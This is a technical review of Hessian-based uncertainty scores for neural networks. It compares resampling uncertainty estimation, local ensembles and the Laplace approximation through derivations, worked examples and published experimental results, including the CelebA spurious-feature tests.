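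The lack of variation across random seeds can't fully explain the gap, because Monte Carlo dropout also uses a single trained network. Fixing the earlier layers probably reduced the influence-based estimates, and the ease of the task probably did too, since a network that fits nearly all its training digits has small gradients. Dropout is also a doubtful standard for how large the estimates should be, because its spread depends on the share of units the user chooses to switch off. Mutual information is roughly proportional to variance, so the gap in standard deviations is only a factor of about three.

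The importance of the seed varies a great deal between tasks. Vary and colleagues trained networks with many seeds on each of several hundred random halves of a training set, and measured how much the output varied between halves and between seeds. The last column of the table, calculated from their ratios, is the share of the total variance that a perfect version of RUE would miss.

| Model and data | Seed variance divided by data variance | Share due to the seed |
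|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 3.43 | 77% |
| BERT on QNLI (matching questions to answers) | 0.19 | 16% |
| GPT-2 on WikiText-2 (encyclopedia text) | 0.39 | 28% |

The photograph classifier started from random weights, while both language models started from pretrained weights. A shared starting point probably keeps the fine-tuned models close together, which would make the missing seed a much smaller problem for RUE. The pattern does not always hold, since training randomness was the larger part for the language model that Jain and Bates fine-tuned on news articles. They measured mutual information, whereas Vary and colleagues used log-odds and losses, and they reweighted the examples instead of leaving half of them out, so the two results are hard to compare directly.

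If the scores are too small by about the same factor everywhere, a user can correct them with held-out data. *Bayesian Conformal Prediction via the Bayesian Bootstrap* (Gibson, 2025) does this with a method similar to RUE that draws the example weights from a Dirichlet distribution. Lower values of the distribution's concentration parameter $\alpha$ make the weights more uneven. With $n$ examples and weights scaled to average 1, each weight has variance $(n-1)/(n\alpha+1)$, or about $1/\alpha$. Because the method also treats predictions as linear in the network weights, reducing $\alpha$ from 1 to 1/4 doubles the score for every input, so tuning $\alpha$ can correct the overall scale of the scores but not their ranking.

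Gibson chose $\alpha$ on held-out data and got mixed results. On MNIST, the uncertainty estimates correlated more strongly with errors (0.39) than Monte Carlo dropout's did (0.30). On California house prices, intervals meant to contain 95% of the true values contained 89.1%, compared with 94.7% for dropout. They also took about eight times as long to compute as dropout's.

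## Local ensembles: measuring what the training data leave undetermined

RUE scores shrink to zero when a network memorises its training data, even on inputs where equally good models disagree. The local ensemble score of Madras and colleagues measures that disagreement among models close to the trained one.

### The score and its proof

A network with $p$ weights has a Hessian with $p$ eigenvectors, $\xi_1,\dots,\xi_p$. Madras and colleagues sort them by the absolute value of their eigenvalues, largest first, and choose a number $m$ after which the eigenvalues are small enough to treat the eigenvectors as flat directions. Scoring an input $x$ then takes three steps.

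1. Calculate the gradient of the prediction with respect to the weights, $g(x)$.
2. Subtract its components along the $m$ steepest eigenvectors.
3. Take the length of the remainder.

As a formula,

$$\mathcal E_m(x) = \Big\|\,g(x) - \sum_{j\le m}\big(\xi_j^\top g(x)\big)\,\xi_j\Big\| = \sqrt{\sum_{j>m}\big(\xi_j^\top g(x)\big)^2}.$$

The two expressions are equal because the eigenvectors are perpendicular and have length 1. The formula doesn't use the label of $x$, so an auditor can score unlabelled inputs as they arrive.

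At a minimum or a saddle point, a small weight change $\Delta$ alters the training loss by about

$$L(\hat\theta+\Delta) - L(\hat\theta) \approx \frac12\sum_{j=1}^p \lambda_j\,(\xi_j^\top\Delta)^2.$$

If $\Delta$ combines only flat directions, every term that remains has a tiny eigenvalue, so the loss hardly changes.

Madras and colleagues prove that the score is proportional to the standard deviation of predictions across the local ensemble. Let $U$ be the matrix whose columns are the $p-m$ flat eigenvectors. Draw a random vector $z$ with mean zero and covariance $\epsilon I$, and keep only its flat part, $\Delta = UU^\top z$. Projecting twice has the same effect as projecting once, so the covariance of $\Delta$ is

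$$UU^\top(\epsilon I)\,UU^\top = \epsilon\,UU^\top.$$

To first order, the prediction changes by $g(x)^\top\Delta$. This change has mean zero and variance

$$\epsilon\,g(x)^\top UU^\top g(x) = \epsilon\,\|U^\top g(x)\|^2 = \epsilon\,\mathcal E_m(x)^2,$$

so its standard deviation is $\sqrt\epsilon\,\mathcal E_m(x)$. The random vector need not be Gaussian. The proof does need moves small enough for the prediction to change linearly.

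The constant $\epsilon$ is arbitrary, so the score can rank inputs but can't give an error bar in the units of the prediction. The constant also affects how well the ensemble preserves the loss, because the random moves raise the loss by $\tfrac12\epsilon\sum_{j>m}\lambda_j$ on average. A million directions with eigenvalues of 0.001 together raise it as much as one direction with an eigenvalue of 1,000. A smaller $\epsilon$ reduces this increase without changing the ranking.

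The theorem describes an imaginary ensemble in which every flat direction gets the same amount of random movement. The size of a movement depends on the units of the weights, so the score does too. In the earlier example, the patient with a collapsed lung and no drain had a score of 0.71. If the drain feature took the value 10 instead of 1, the flat direction would become $(10,-1)/\sqrt{101}$ and the score would rise to almost 1, although the perfect models would make the same predictions as before. Experiments are needed to show whether the score matches the spread of real trained networks.

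### Finding the steep directions

The largest network that Madras and colleagues tested had 1.37 million weights. Its full Hessian would have 1.9 trillion entries and fill about 7.5 terabytes at four bytes each. They never build this matrix. They need only the $m$ steep eigenvectors, because what remains of the gradient after step 2 is the flat part. An algorithm can find these eigenvectors by repeatedly multiplying vectors by the Hessian.

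The product of the Hessian with a vector $v$ is the rate at which the loss gradient changes as the weights move along $v$:

$$Hv = \lim_{r\to0}\frac{\nabla L(\hat\theta + rv) - \nabla L(\hat\theta)}{r}.$$

Automatic differentiation, the software technique that computes gradients in training, can calculate this product exactly. Miani, Beretta and Hauberg (2024) report in *Sketched Lanczos uncertainty score* that a closely related product takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary gradient.

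The Lanczos iteration uses these products to build up a set of perpendicular vectors $q_1, q_2, \dots$ as follows.

1. Start from a random vector $q_1$ of length 1.
2. Calculate $z = Hq_k$ and record $\alpha_k = q_k^\top z$.
3. Subtract from $z$ its components along all the vectors found so far, and then do so a second time to remove what rounding errors left behind.
4. Record the length of the result, $\beta_k = \|z\|$, and set $q_{k+1} = z/\beta_k$.
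5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are enough vectors.
6. Arrange the $\alpha_k$ on the diagonal of a small matrix and the $\beta_k$ on either side of it. The eigenvalues of this matrix approximate the most extreme eigenvalues of $H$, and its eigenvectors specify how to combine the $q_k$ into approximate eigenvectors of $H$.

The method finds steep directions first because each multiplication by $H$ stretches a vector most along them. The last step recombines the $q_k$ without changing the subspace they span, so the analyst needs it only to remove the steepest few directions, not to remove every direction the iteration has produced.

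With exact arithmetic, step 3 would involve only the two most recent vectors, since $z$ would already be perpendicular to the earlier ones. Miani and colleagues call this the low-memory version because it keeps only three vectors at a time. In practice, rounding errors accumulate until the vectors are far from perpendicular. Correcting each new vector against all the earlier ones fixes this, but requires keeping them all in memory. For 3,000 vectors and 1.37 million weights, that takes about 16 gigabytes, compared with 16 megabytes for three vectors. Miani and colleagues later reduced the memory needed by compressing each vector as soon as it is computed and making the compressed vectors perpendicular at the end.

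Once the eigenvectors are in memory, they can be reused for every new input. Each input then requires one gradient and $m$ dot products, with no further use of the training data. Methods that solve a new inverse-Hessian problem for each input can't reuse work this way. Trying other values of $m$ also takes little computation, because each extra direction only subtracts one more squared dot product from the squared length of the gradient. Madras and colleagues name memory, rather than time, as the main constraint, and it limited the values of $m$ they could use.

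They also saved time by estimating each Hessian product from small random batches. For the largest network they used five batches of 16 images, so each product reflected only 80 training images. The vectors stay perpendicular under this noise, but they approximate the true eigenvectors less well. In a small test problem, some estimated eigenvectors pointed in quite different directions from the true ones, but the score still detected unfamiliar inputs well.

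### Choosing how many directions to remove

The example of the lung and the drain has two eigenvalues, 200 and 0, so the right choice is $m=1$. With $m=0$, the score is the full length of the gradient. The patient with both features then scores 1.41 and the patient without a drain scores 1, so the well-determined prediction looks less reliable. Setting $m=2$ removes the whole gradient, and every patient scores zero.

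The same errors are less obvious in a real network. When $m$ is too low, some well-determined directions count as flat, and inputs get high scores for sensitivity to directions that the training data constrain. When $m$ is too high, the score omits some undetermined directions, and inputs that should get high scores no longer do.

Madras and colleagues illustrated this with a curve-fitting problem. They trained networks on noisy samples of $\sin 4x$ from the intervals $[-1,0]$ and $[1,2]$, and scored inputs between $-3$ and 4. Each network had two hidden layers of three units and 22 weights in total. Removing just two directions gave an AUROC above 0.9 for telling inputs outside the training intervals from those inside. Removing ten worked best, and removing more discarded flat directions that the score depends on. They found this optimum using inputs they knew to be unfamiliar, which the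 user of a deployed model may not have.

Another way to choose $m$ is to look at the eigenvalues themselves. Kempkes, Spiegelberg and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting underdetermination in parameterized quantum circuits*, did this for small quantum circuits, which are programs for a quantum computer. Training tunes a circuit's adjustable settings as it tunes a network's weights, so the circuit also has a training loss, a Hessian and a local ensemble score. They plotted the eigenvalues in order of size and set the cutoff where the remaining ones were close to zero. This gave $m=6$ for a circuit that classified iris flowers, $m=5$ for a curve-fitting circuit with 14 parameters, and $m=25$ for a larger circuit that classified images of clothing.

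On the iris data, they trained 20 circuits from different starting points. Across the test flowers, the average score had a correlation of 0.86 with the standard deviation of the 20 predictions. All 20 circuits classified every test flower correctly, so the score tracked differences between models that were unrelated to mistakes.

The curve-fitting results show the same distinction. Kempkes and colleagues repeated the $\sin 4x$ problem, and the circuits predicted the curve fairly well even outside the training intervals, because their outputs are naturally built from sines and cosines. They did much worse there on data from a straight line, but the score was high there in both cases. The high score on the sine curve was correct in that the training data did leave other answers open, but a user who discarded those predictions would have lost some good ones.

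Quantum computers estimate each output by repeated measurement, which adds random error. Kempkes and colleagues used either the score or the spread of predictions to separate inputs inside the training intervals from those outside, and the score was more accurate at most noise levels. However, they averaged the score over ten trained circuits, so this comparison doesn't show how accurate a single circuit's score would be. When they rotated the clothing test images, the average score rose with the angle.

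Choosing the cutoff by eye works if the eigenvalues fall into a large group and a small group, a split that is easy to see in a circuit with 14 parameters. In ordinary networks, Miani and colleagues found that the eigenvalues decay roughly exponentially, with no obvious gap. They measured the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix, which is the Hessian without the part that comes from the network's own curvature. With $n$ training examples and $t$ outputs, at most $nt$ of its eigenvalues can be nonzero, which limits $m$ for a very large network trained on few data.

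Where there is no gap, the user has to decide how much extra training loss is acceptable. Madras and colleagues suggest fixing the length $r$ of a small weight change and a tolerance $\delta$ for the loss. Since the loss rises by at most about $\tfrac12r^2|\lambda_{m+1}|$ in the flat subspace, the smallest suitable $m$ is the first for which

$$\tfrac12\,r^2\,|\lambda_{m+1}| \le \delta.$$

With moves of length $r = 0.1$ and a tolerance of $\delta = 0.5$, the rule excludes all directions with eigenvalues above 100. Choosing $r$ and $\delta$ still takes judgment, but the choice affects $m$ less when the eigenvalues decay exponentially. If they halve every 20 directions, a tolerance ten times stricter adds only about 66 directions to $m$.

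Madras and colleagues also moved the weights and measured the loss on four tabular data sets. They compared random moves in the flat directions with Monte Carlo dropout, which switched off each weight with probability 0.1, and scaled the random moves to the same average size as the changes from dropout. The random moves increased the training loss less as $m$ grew, and for most values of $m$ they increased it far less than dropout did. This confirms that the flat directions stay fairly flat for moves of a realistic size, where the quadratic formula might have failed. An auditor could plot the increase in loss against $m$ for a deployed model and use the plot to choose $m$, without needing any unfamiliar inputs.

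Dawid, Huembeli and colleagues (2021) give a rougher guide in *Hessian-based toolbox for reliable and interpretable machine learning in physics*, citing earlier findings that a classifier has about as many steep directions as it has classes, minus one. They applied both RUE and local ensembles to a network with about a thousand weights that recognises phases of a quantum system. They also note that trained networks usually keep some small negative eigenvalues, which mark directions where the loss would still fall. Sorting eigenvalues by absolute size treats these directions like any other flat direction.

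### Agreement with trained ensembles

To compare the score with actual retraining, Madras and colleagues trained twenty networks on each of four tabular data sets, changing only the random seed. For each test input, they compared the average score over the twenty networks with the standard deviation of the twenty predictions. The correlation was 0.87 for wine quality, 0.76 for both Boston house prices and abalone age, and 0.50 for diabetes progression.

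These are good results for a method that examines only the immediate surroundings of each network. The score accounts for about three quarters of the variation in the spread on the wine data and a quarter on the diabetes data. Madras and colleagues point out that the spreads on the diabetes data were about ten times as large as on the other data sets, which they take as a sign of noisier data. Some of the difference may come from the units, because they describe rescaling the input features but not the targets, and the diabetes target runs from 25 to 346, while the house prices run from 5 to 50.

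The correlations use scores averaged over twenty networks, and the averaging probably removed a good deal of noise. Someone with a single deployed model has only one score per input, so the agreement for that model is likely to be weaker.

### Broken relationships in tabular data

The next experiment tests the situation that the score was designed for, in which the training data contain two features that always go together and the test data separate them. Madras and colleagues created such features artificially in the same four data sets. They picked two existing features at random and added a new one,

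$$\tilde x = \beta x_i + (1-\beta)x_j,$$

with $\beta$ drawn at random between 0 and 1. Because the new feature repeats information from the old ones, a network can rely on either without any change in its training loss. For the unfamiliar test inputs, they drew the new feature independently of the other two. Each value still looked ordinary, and only the relationship was broken.

They added one to five such features, and in some versions added random noise to them. They then tested whether the score ranked inputs with broken relationships above the others. They compared this score with the distance from each input to its nearest neighbour in a set of ordinary examples, measured on the raw inputs, on all the network's internal activations, or on the activations of its last hidden layer. Local ensembles had a higher AUROC than all three distances on the wine data for every number of added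 features, and the results on the other data sets were similar.

The task became harder for every method as the noise increased. On the wine data, the plotted AUROCs range from about 0.6 to 1.0 without noise, and from about 0.55 to 0.85 at the highest noise level. A linear model with 1,000 examples, independent standardised features and $\beta = 0.5$ helps to explain why. Without noise, its loss has zero curvature along the direction that trades the new feature against the old ones. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 raises the curvature to about 7, and 0.5 raises it to about 160, compared with 1,000 or more in the steep directions. The noise partly breaks the relationship between the new feature and the old ones in the training data too, so the network gets some evidence about which feature to use and the flat direction becomes less flat.

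Monte Carlo dropout did not match local ensembles on the noise-free version of this task. This is consistent with the earlier finding that dropout moves the weights in directions that worsen the fit, so much of the spread in its predictions comes from models that are inconsistent with the training data.

### Faces with glasses and hats

The hardest test used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no annotations each. Madras and colleagues chose one annotation ("male" or "attractive") as the label to predict and another ("eyeglasses" or "wearing hat") as a misleading cue. They trained each network only on photographs in which the two annotations agreed, for example men with glasses and women without. The two disagreed in half the test photographs.

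The networks mostly learned the companion. They made errors on 1% to 6% of the photographs that followed the pattern and on 90% to 98% of those that broke it, so a good reliability score should separate the two groups. Of the experiments, this one is closest to the problem of the collapsed lung and the drain.

For a classifier, the score has two versions. The prediction form uses the gradient of the network's output, as before. The loss form uses the gradient of the loss on the test input, which requires the correct label. Because that label is unknown at test time, Madras and colleagues calculated the score for each possible label and kept the smallest value.

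The next table gives the AUROC of each method for identifying the photographs that broke the pattern, with $m = 3{,}000$ for local ensembles. "Maximum probability" is 1 minus the probability the network gave its chosen class. The last column is the average of the other four.

| Score | Male, glasses | Male, hat | Attractive, glasses | Attractive, hat | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 0.738 | 0.677 | 0.461 | 0.433 | 0.58 |
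| Nearest neighbour, pixels | 0.561 | 0.550 | 0.521 | 0.547 | 0.54 |
| Nearest neighbour, all activations | 0.584 | 0.578 | 0.503 | 0.533 | 0.55 |
| Nearest neighbour, last layer | 0.589 | 0.517 | 0.480 | 0.497 | 0.52 |
| Local ensembles, loss form | 0.770 | 0.684 | 0.454 | 0.456 | 0.59 |
| Local ensembles, prediction form | 0.364 | 0.544 | 0.519 | 0.582 | 0.50 |

Madras and colleagues describe their method as the best on most of the tasks, but this is true only if the user can pick the better form of the score for each task. The loss form did best when the label was "male" but fell below chance on both tasks with the label "attractive". The prediction form did best on "attractive" with hats, but it scored 0.364 on "male" with glasses, so it tended to rate the wrong photographs as reliable. This form's average over the four tasks was exactly chance. Only two of the improvements over the other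 methods were statistically significant, one with each form.

The loss form's best result also owes much to the network's ordinary confidence. For a classifier with two classes, let $q$ be the predicted probability of the first class and $h(x)$ the log-odds, the number that the network converts into $q$. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient for a label $y$ of 0 or 1 is $(q-y)\,\nabla_\theta h(x)$. Taking the smaller of the two possible scores gives

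$$\min(q,\,1-q)\times\big\|U^\top\nabla_\theta h(x)\big\|.$$

The first factor is the maximum-probability score. Madras and colleagues noticed that the two methods rose and fell together and suspected such a link. Only the second factor depends on the flat directions, and multiplying by it changed the AUROC by between $-0.007$ and $+0.032$.

The prediction form was presumably this second factor alone. If it had used the gradient of $q$ instead of that of the log-odds, the two forms would differ by a factor of at most two for any photograph, and the gap between 0.770 and 0.364 would be hard to explain. On this reading, the flat directions alone gave a misleading signal on "male" with glasses, and the network's confidence compensated.

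Madras and colleagues looked to the eigenvalues for an explanation. The two networks for "attractive" had larger eigenvalues, which may be harder for the loss form to handle. On the two tasks with significant improvements, the largest negative eigenvalue was small relative to the largest positive one, and removing more directions improved the results. The other two networks may have stopped too far from a minimum, in which case the reasoning behind the score doesn't apply to them. With only one network per task, these patterns could easily be coincidences.

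The value of $m$ may also have been too low, since memory limited it to 3,000 directions, only 0.2% of the network's 1.37 million. Small weight changes may also be unable to turn a detector of glasses into a detector of faces of one sex. The linear model of the lung and the drain already has a weight for each feature, and a slight shift from one to the other leaves the fit intact. A network that never learned the second feature may need much larger weight changes to use it, and the gradient at its current weights would then contain little information about the alternative.

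### Choosing which images to label

The last experiment tested the score in active learning, where it determines which examples a person should label next. Madras and colleagues began with 20 labelled images, two from each of ten classes. In each round they trained a small network, scored 500 unlabelled images with the loss form, and added the ten highest-scoring images, with their labels, to the training set. They ran up to 100 rounds on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and compared the results with those from adding ten randomly chosen images per round.

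Training on the images that local ensembles selected gave lower error rates on both data sets, and the advantage grew in later rounds. Using more than ten eigenvectors brought no improvement. Ten is close to the nine steep directions that the rule about classes would give for a ten-class problem. The same rule would give only one direction for the CelebA networks, where removing thousands helped on some tasks, so it isn't a safe guide in general.

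Random selection is a weak baseline here. The loss form tends to be high when the network is unsure, meaning its output is far from every possible label. Labelling the images on which a network is least confident is an old and simple strategy for active learning, and Madras and colleagues did not test it. The experiment shows that the score picks useful images, but not whether the flat directions contribute to this.

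### The 2021 revision

In their 2020 conference paper, Madras, Atwood and D'Amour treated underdetermination as one form of extrapolation and called their result an extrapolation score. In December 2021, they revised the paper under the title *Detecting Underspecification with Local Ensembles* and renamed the result an underspecification score. The new name describes the method better, because an input can be unlike anything in the training data and still get the same prediction from every model that fits the data, for example when the models have all learned the same straight line.

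The correlations with trained ensembles, the AUROCs on CelebA and the networks' error rates are identical in the two versions, and the weak results remain. The revision doesn't include the comparison with dropout or the rule for choosing $m$ from a tolerance on the loss. In place of that rule, Madras and colleagues suggest that statistics of the whole set of eigenvalues might show how to choose $m$, but they leave this to future work.

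## Choosing between scores built on the Hessian

RUE measures data variability, the local ensemble score measures underdetermination, and the Laplace approximation mixes the two. All three combine the gradient of the prediction with the Hessian of the training loss, but differ in how heavily they count each direction in weight space.

### One gradient, three weightings

Let $a_j = \xi_j^\top g(x)$ be the component of the prediction gradient along the Hessian eigenvector $\xi_j$, and let $b_{ij}$ be the component of training example $i$'s loss gradient along the same eigenvector. With $\lambda_j$ for the eigenvalues and $\alpha$ for the damping constant, the squared scores are

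$$s^2_{\text{Laplace}} = \sum_j \frac{a_j^2}{\lambda_j+\alpha}, \qquad s^2_{\text{local}} = \sum_{j>m} a_j^2, \qquad s^2_{\text{RUE}} = \sum_i\Big(\sum_j \frac{a_j\,b_{ij}}{\lambda_j+\alpha}\Big)^2.$$

In the Laplace approximation, $\alpha$ is also the prior precision, the inverse of each weight's prior variance.

The RUE formula simplifies if $LL^\top$, the matrix of training gradients, has the same eigenvectors as the Hessian. Each squared component $a_j^2$ then has the weight $s_j/(\lambda_j+\alpha)^2$, where $s_j = \sum_i b_{ij}^2$ is the total squared training gradient along eigenvector $j$. If $LL^\top$ is also close to $H$, as it should be in large samples when the model's noise assumptions are correct, then $s_j \approx \lambda_j$. The next table gives the weights in that case for $\alpha = 1$, with the local ensemble's cutoff between eigenvalues of 1 and 0.1.

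| Eigenvalue | Laplace | RUE | Local ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.083 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.083 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.010 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

RUE and Laplace give the same weight to directions with large Hessian eigenvalues, but they differ once the eigenvalue falls to the size of the damping $\alpha$. Below that, the Laplace weight levels off at $1/\alpha$, while the RUE weight drops back to zero.

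The Laplace weights resemble the local ensemble's, but with a gradual cutoff instead of a sharp one. As Miani and colleagues point out in *Sketched Lanczos uncertainty score*, $\alpha$ controls how many eigenvectors matter in the Laplace score, as $m$ does in a local ensemble. In *Bayes without Underfitting*, Miani, Roy and Hauberg (2024) turn the local ensemble into an approximate posterior by giving every flat direction a variance of $1/\alpha$ and every other direction none. They prove that its covariance matrix differs from the Laplace one by at most $1/(\tau+\alpha)$, where $\tau$ is the smallest nonzero eigenvalue. This bound is small if a wide gap separates the flat directions from the rest. If the network's nonzero eigenvalues run down almost to zero, the bound approaches $1/\alpha$, the Laplace variance in a flat direction, so it guarantees very little.

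RUE and Laplace can also differ in steep directions if $LL^\top$ is far from $H$, as it is in networks that have memorised their training sets. For example, if a classifier gives the right class a probability of 99% on every training case, each case adds $0.99\times0.01 = 0.0099$ to the curvature, measured in log-odds, and $0.01^2 = 0.0001$ to the squared gradients. If the 99% were accurate, one case in a hundred would be wrong and would add 0.98 to the squared gradients, making the two totals equal. Because no case is wrong here, $LL^\top$ is about a hundredth of $H$, and the undamped RUE score is about a tenth of the Laplace score.

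### Two inputs that always agree in training

Slightly extending the three-point example used for RUE shows how much the scores can differ. The model is now $\hat y = \theta_1x_1 + \theta_2x_2$, and the training inputs are (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), with targets 1.2, 1.8 and 3.3. The fit is best whenever $\theta_1+\theta_2 = 1.05$. The Hessian has eigenvalues of 28 along $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and 0 along $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, while $LL^\top$ has eigenvalues of 1.17 and 0 along the same directions.

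The test point (4, 4) follows the training pattern. Its prediction gradient has a squared component of 32 in the steep direction and none in the flat one. The test point (4, 0) breaks the pattern, and its gradient has a squared component of 8 in each direction. With damping of 1, a noise variance of 1 for Laplace and $m=1$ for the local ensemble, the squared scores at (4, 0) are

$$s^2_{\text{RUE}} = \frac{8\times1.17}{29^2} + \frac{8\times 0}{1^2} = 0.011, \qquad s^2_{\text{Laplace}} = \frac{8}{29}+\frac{8}{1} = 8.28, \qquad s^2_{\text{local}} = 8.$$

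The square roots are in the table, along with the scores at (4, 4) and the results for other amounts of damping.

| Damping | RUE at (4, 4) | RUE at (4, 0) | Laplace at (4, 4) | Laplace at (4, 0) | Local ensemble at (4, 4) | Local ensemble at (4, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 1.07 | 8.96 | 0 | 2.83 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 1.05 | 2.88 | 0 | 2.83 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 1.01 | 0 | 2.83 |
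| 100 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0 | 2.83 |

RUE rates (4, 0) as twice as reliable as (4, 4), whatever the damping. A step along the flat direction leaves all three training predictions unchanged, so the training examples' gradients have no component in that direction, and reweighting the examples cannot move the weights along it. Real refits from the same initial weights would not move them along it either, as in the lung and drain example, so the result is not an approximation error. RUE is a reasonable estimate of how much a prediction would vary if the training data were redrawn, but a user who reads it as a general measure of trust will accept the prediction at (4, 0) too easily.

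The Laplace score at (4, 0) is large, but its size comes almost entirely from the damping. Miani (2026), in *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong*, proves a general version of this for linear models. If the prior is equally wide in all directions, the posterior is exactly as wide as the prior in directions the data don't constrain. Miani illustrates this with a straight line fitted to a single point. Infinitely many lines pass through the point, and the spread among them depends only on the prior, however precise the measurement. Heavy damping can also reverse the ranking. In the present example, damping above 14 makes (4, 0) look like the more reliable of the two points, because the Laplace score is then close to the plain length of the gradient divided by a constant.

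The local ensemble score picks out (4, 0) without any damping, but it's zero at (4, 4), where three noisy points still leave some doubt about the slope. If the training errors were ten times as large, RUE would rise tenfold, but the local ensemble score would not change.

If the noise variance for Laplace is corrected to 0.045, as in the one-weight example, and the prior precision stays at 1, the scores are 0.23 at (4, 4) and 2.83 at (4, 0). These are close to the RUE score at the ordinary point and the local ensemble score at the other, so a properly scaled Laplace score is more attractive than it looks in the table. The scaling matters in practice. On the Boston house prices, Schulam and Saria report an NLL of 4.12 for Laplace and 2.54 for RUE. Both forecasts had the same centre and the same allowance for noise, so the Laplace spread must have been too wide. An NLL of 4.12 implies a typical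 standard deviation of about 24, for prices that run from 5 to 50.

### Nearly flat directions in networks

Madras and colleagues argue that RUE and Laplace both fail when the data leave a prediction undetermined, because the Hessian is then close to singular. The example supports this for exactly flat directions, although the two scores fail in opposite ways. In networks, most directions are only nearly flat, and RUE behaves differently in those directions.

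Suppose the two inputs had differed slightly in training, enough to raise the zero eigenvalue to 0.01, with training errors of the same typical size. The squared training gradient in that direction would be about $0.045\times0.01 = 0.00045$. Without damping, the RUE score at (4, 0) would be 6.0, because dividing by $0.01^2$ magnifies this small value. With damping of 1, the score would be 0.12, so damping is what keeps RUE low in a nearly flat direction.

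Some of that suppression is realistic. Gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ takes roughly $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps to converge along a direction with eigenvalue $\lambda$. With an eigenvalue of 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.001, that is about 100,000 steps. A network that stops earlier hardly moves along this direction, whichever examples it trains on. Moderate damping may therefore bring RUE closer to actual retraining, even though it hides what the data do not determine.

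For ordinary test inputs, the choice of score may hardly affect the ranking. Nilsen, Munthe-Kaas and colleagues (2019), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Learning Classification by the Delta Method*, calculated three versions of the score for two small image classifiers, using the inverse Hessian, the inverse of $LL^\top$, and the sandwich of the two. The results were almost perfectly correlated and differed only in scale. Their sandwich differs slightly from RUE because they also added the damping to the gradient matrix, which made the covariance $\tilde H^{-1}(LL^\top+\alpha I)\tilde H^{-1}$. In a flat direction this gives a weight of $\alpha/\alpha^2 = 1/\alpha$, the same as Laplace. In the worked example it would raise the score at (4, 0) from 0.11 to 2.83, so software that offers a "sandwich" score may behave like RUE or like Laplace, depending on whether it adds $\alpha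 I$ to the gradient matrix.

The same experiments help explain the agreement. The gradients of ordinary training and test images were close to zero in the nearly flat directions, so the weights given to those directions made no difference. The gradient of an out-of-distribution image still had sizeable components beyond the 1,500 steepest directions.

A comparison with real retraining has the same limit. Nilsen, Munthe-Kaas and colleagues (2021), in *A Comparison of the Delta Method and the Bootstrap in Deep Learning Classification*, trained 100 networks on bootstrap samples and compared their spread with the score computed from one network using the damped inverse of $LL^\top$. The score accounted for 94% of the variation in the bootstrap spread on MNIST and 90% on CIFAR-10, though it was too large on MNIST and too small on CIFAR-10. These percentages probably overstate how well the score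 matches retraining, because the comparison pooled all ten class probabilities for each image. Any score for a predicted probability $p$ contains the factor $p(1-p)$, which is near zero for most classes of most images, so two scores that shared nothing else would still be correlated.

On unfamiliar inputs, Laplace and local ensembles also give similar rankings if both use the full eigenvectors. Miani, Roy and Hauberg trained an image network with 4 million weights on celebrity photographs, holding out three kinds of face. They then tested whether each score could detect the held-out faces and photographs of food. The table gives the AUROCs.

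| Score | Food | Bald | Eyeglasses | Moustache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 0.954 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Local ensemble | 0.951 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Laplace, diagonal only | 0.797 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.45 |

The diagonal version stores one number per weight and ignores how weights can compensate for each other. In the worked example, both diagonal entries of the Hessian are 14, so neither weight looks unconstrained on its own. With damping of 1, the diagonal Laplace score ranks the two test points in the wrong order, giving 1.46 at (4, 4) and 1.03 at (4, 0). For detecting broken patterns, keeping the correlations between weights seems to matter much more than choosing between Laplace and a local ensemble. The experiment didn't include RUE.

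### Setting the damping

Schulam and Saria's rule for RUE is to add enough damping to raise the Hessian's smallest eigenvalue to at least 1. The rule is easy to apply, but the right amount of damping depends on the scale of the loss. Schulam and Saria sum the loss over the training examples, while Dawid and colleagues, who follow the rule in their physics study, average it. With 1,000 examples, averaging divides every eigenvalue by 1,000, so a damping of 1 is a thousand times larger relative to the curvature. It therefore helps to check whether a paper sums or averages the loss before copying its damping value.

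The rule also depends on the most negative eigenvalue. If that is $-5$, the rule adds 6 to every eigenvalue, so flat directions get a damped eigenvalue of 6 and the direction with negative curvature gets 1. RUE and Laplace then divide by the smallest number in a direction where the loss isn't at a minimum. For influence functions, Dawid and colleagues add only 0.01 more than is needed to remove the negative eigenvalues. With their damping, the inverse Hessian in this example would have an entry of 100 for the negative direction and about 0.2 for the flat ones.

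Nilsen and colleagues found in 2019 experiments that these negative eigenvalues are mostly noise. Across 16 networks trained from different initial weights, the largest eigenvalues were stable while the smallest varied widely. They therefore computed only the largest eigenvalues and set all the others to roughly the strength of the penalty on large weights, rather than shifting the whole spectrum.

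Another solution is to use the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix, which has no negative eigenvalues for the usual losses. Miani, Roy and Hauberg also prefer it for local ensembles. A direction can be flat in the full Hessian because effects on different examples cancel out, whereas moving along a direction with a zero eigenvalue in the Gauss–Newton matrix leaves every training prediction unchanged to first order.

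Users of Laplace usually try several prior precisions and keep the one that performs best on held-out data. This works poorly for flat directions if the held-out data follow the same pattern as the training data. In the worked example, changing the damping from 0.1 to 10 lowers the Laplace score at (4, 4) only from 1.07 to 0.92, but lowers the score at (4, 0) from 8.96 to 1.01. Validation points like (4, 4) therefore contain almost no information about which damping value is better. The validation set needs some inputs that break the pattern, and the user has to guess which patterns might break.

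The marginal likelihood, the probability of the training data averaged over the prior, gives a way to set $\alpha$ without held-out data. For the approximate posterior of Miani, Roy and Hauberg, it has a simple optimum,

$$\alpha^* = \frac{k}{\|\hat\theta\|^2},$$

where $k$ is the number of directions that the data determine. (The paper prints the reciprocal, which has the units of a variance and is presumably a slip.) The formula takes the overall size of the trained weights as a guide to how far they might plausibly vary in the flat directions. That is a sensible default, but it's still an assumption about directions on which the data are silent.

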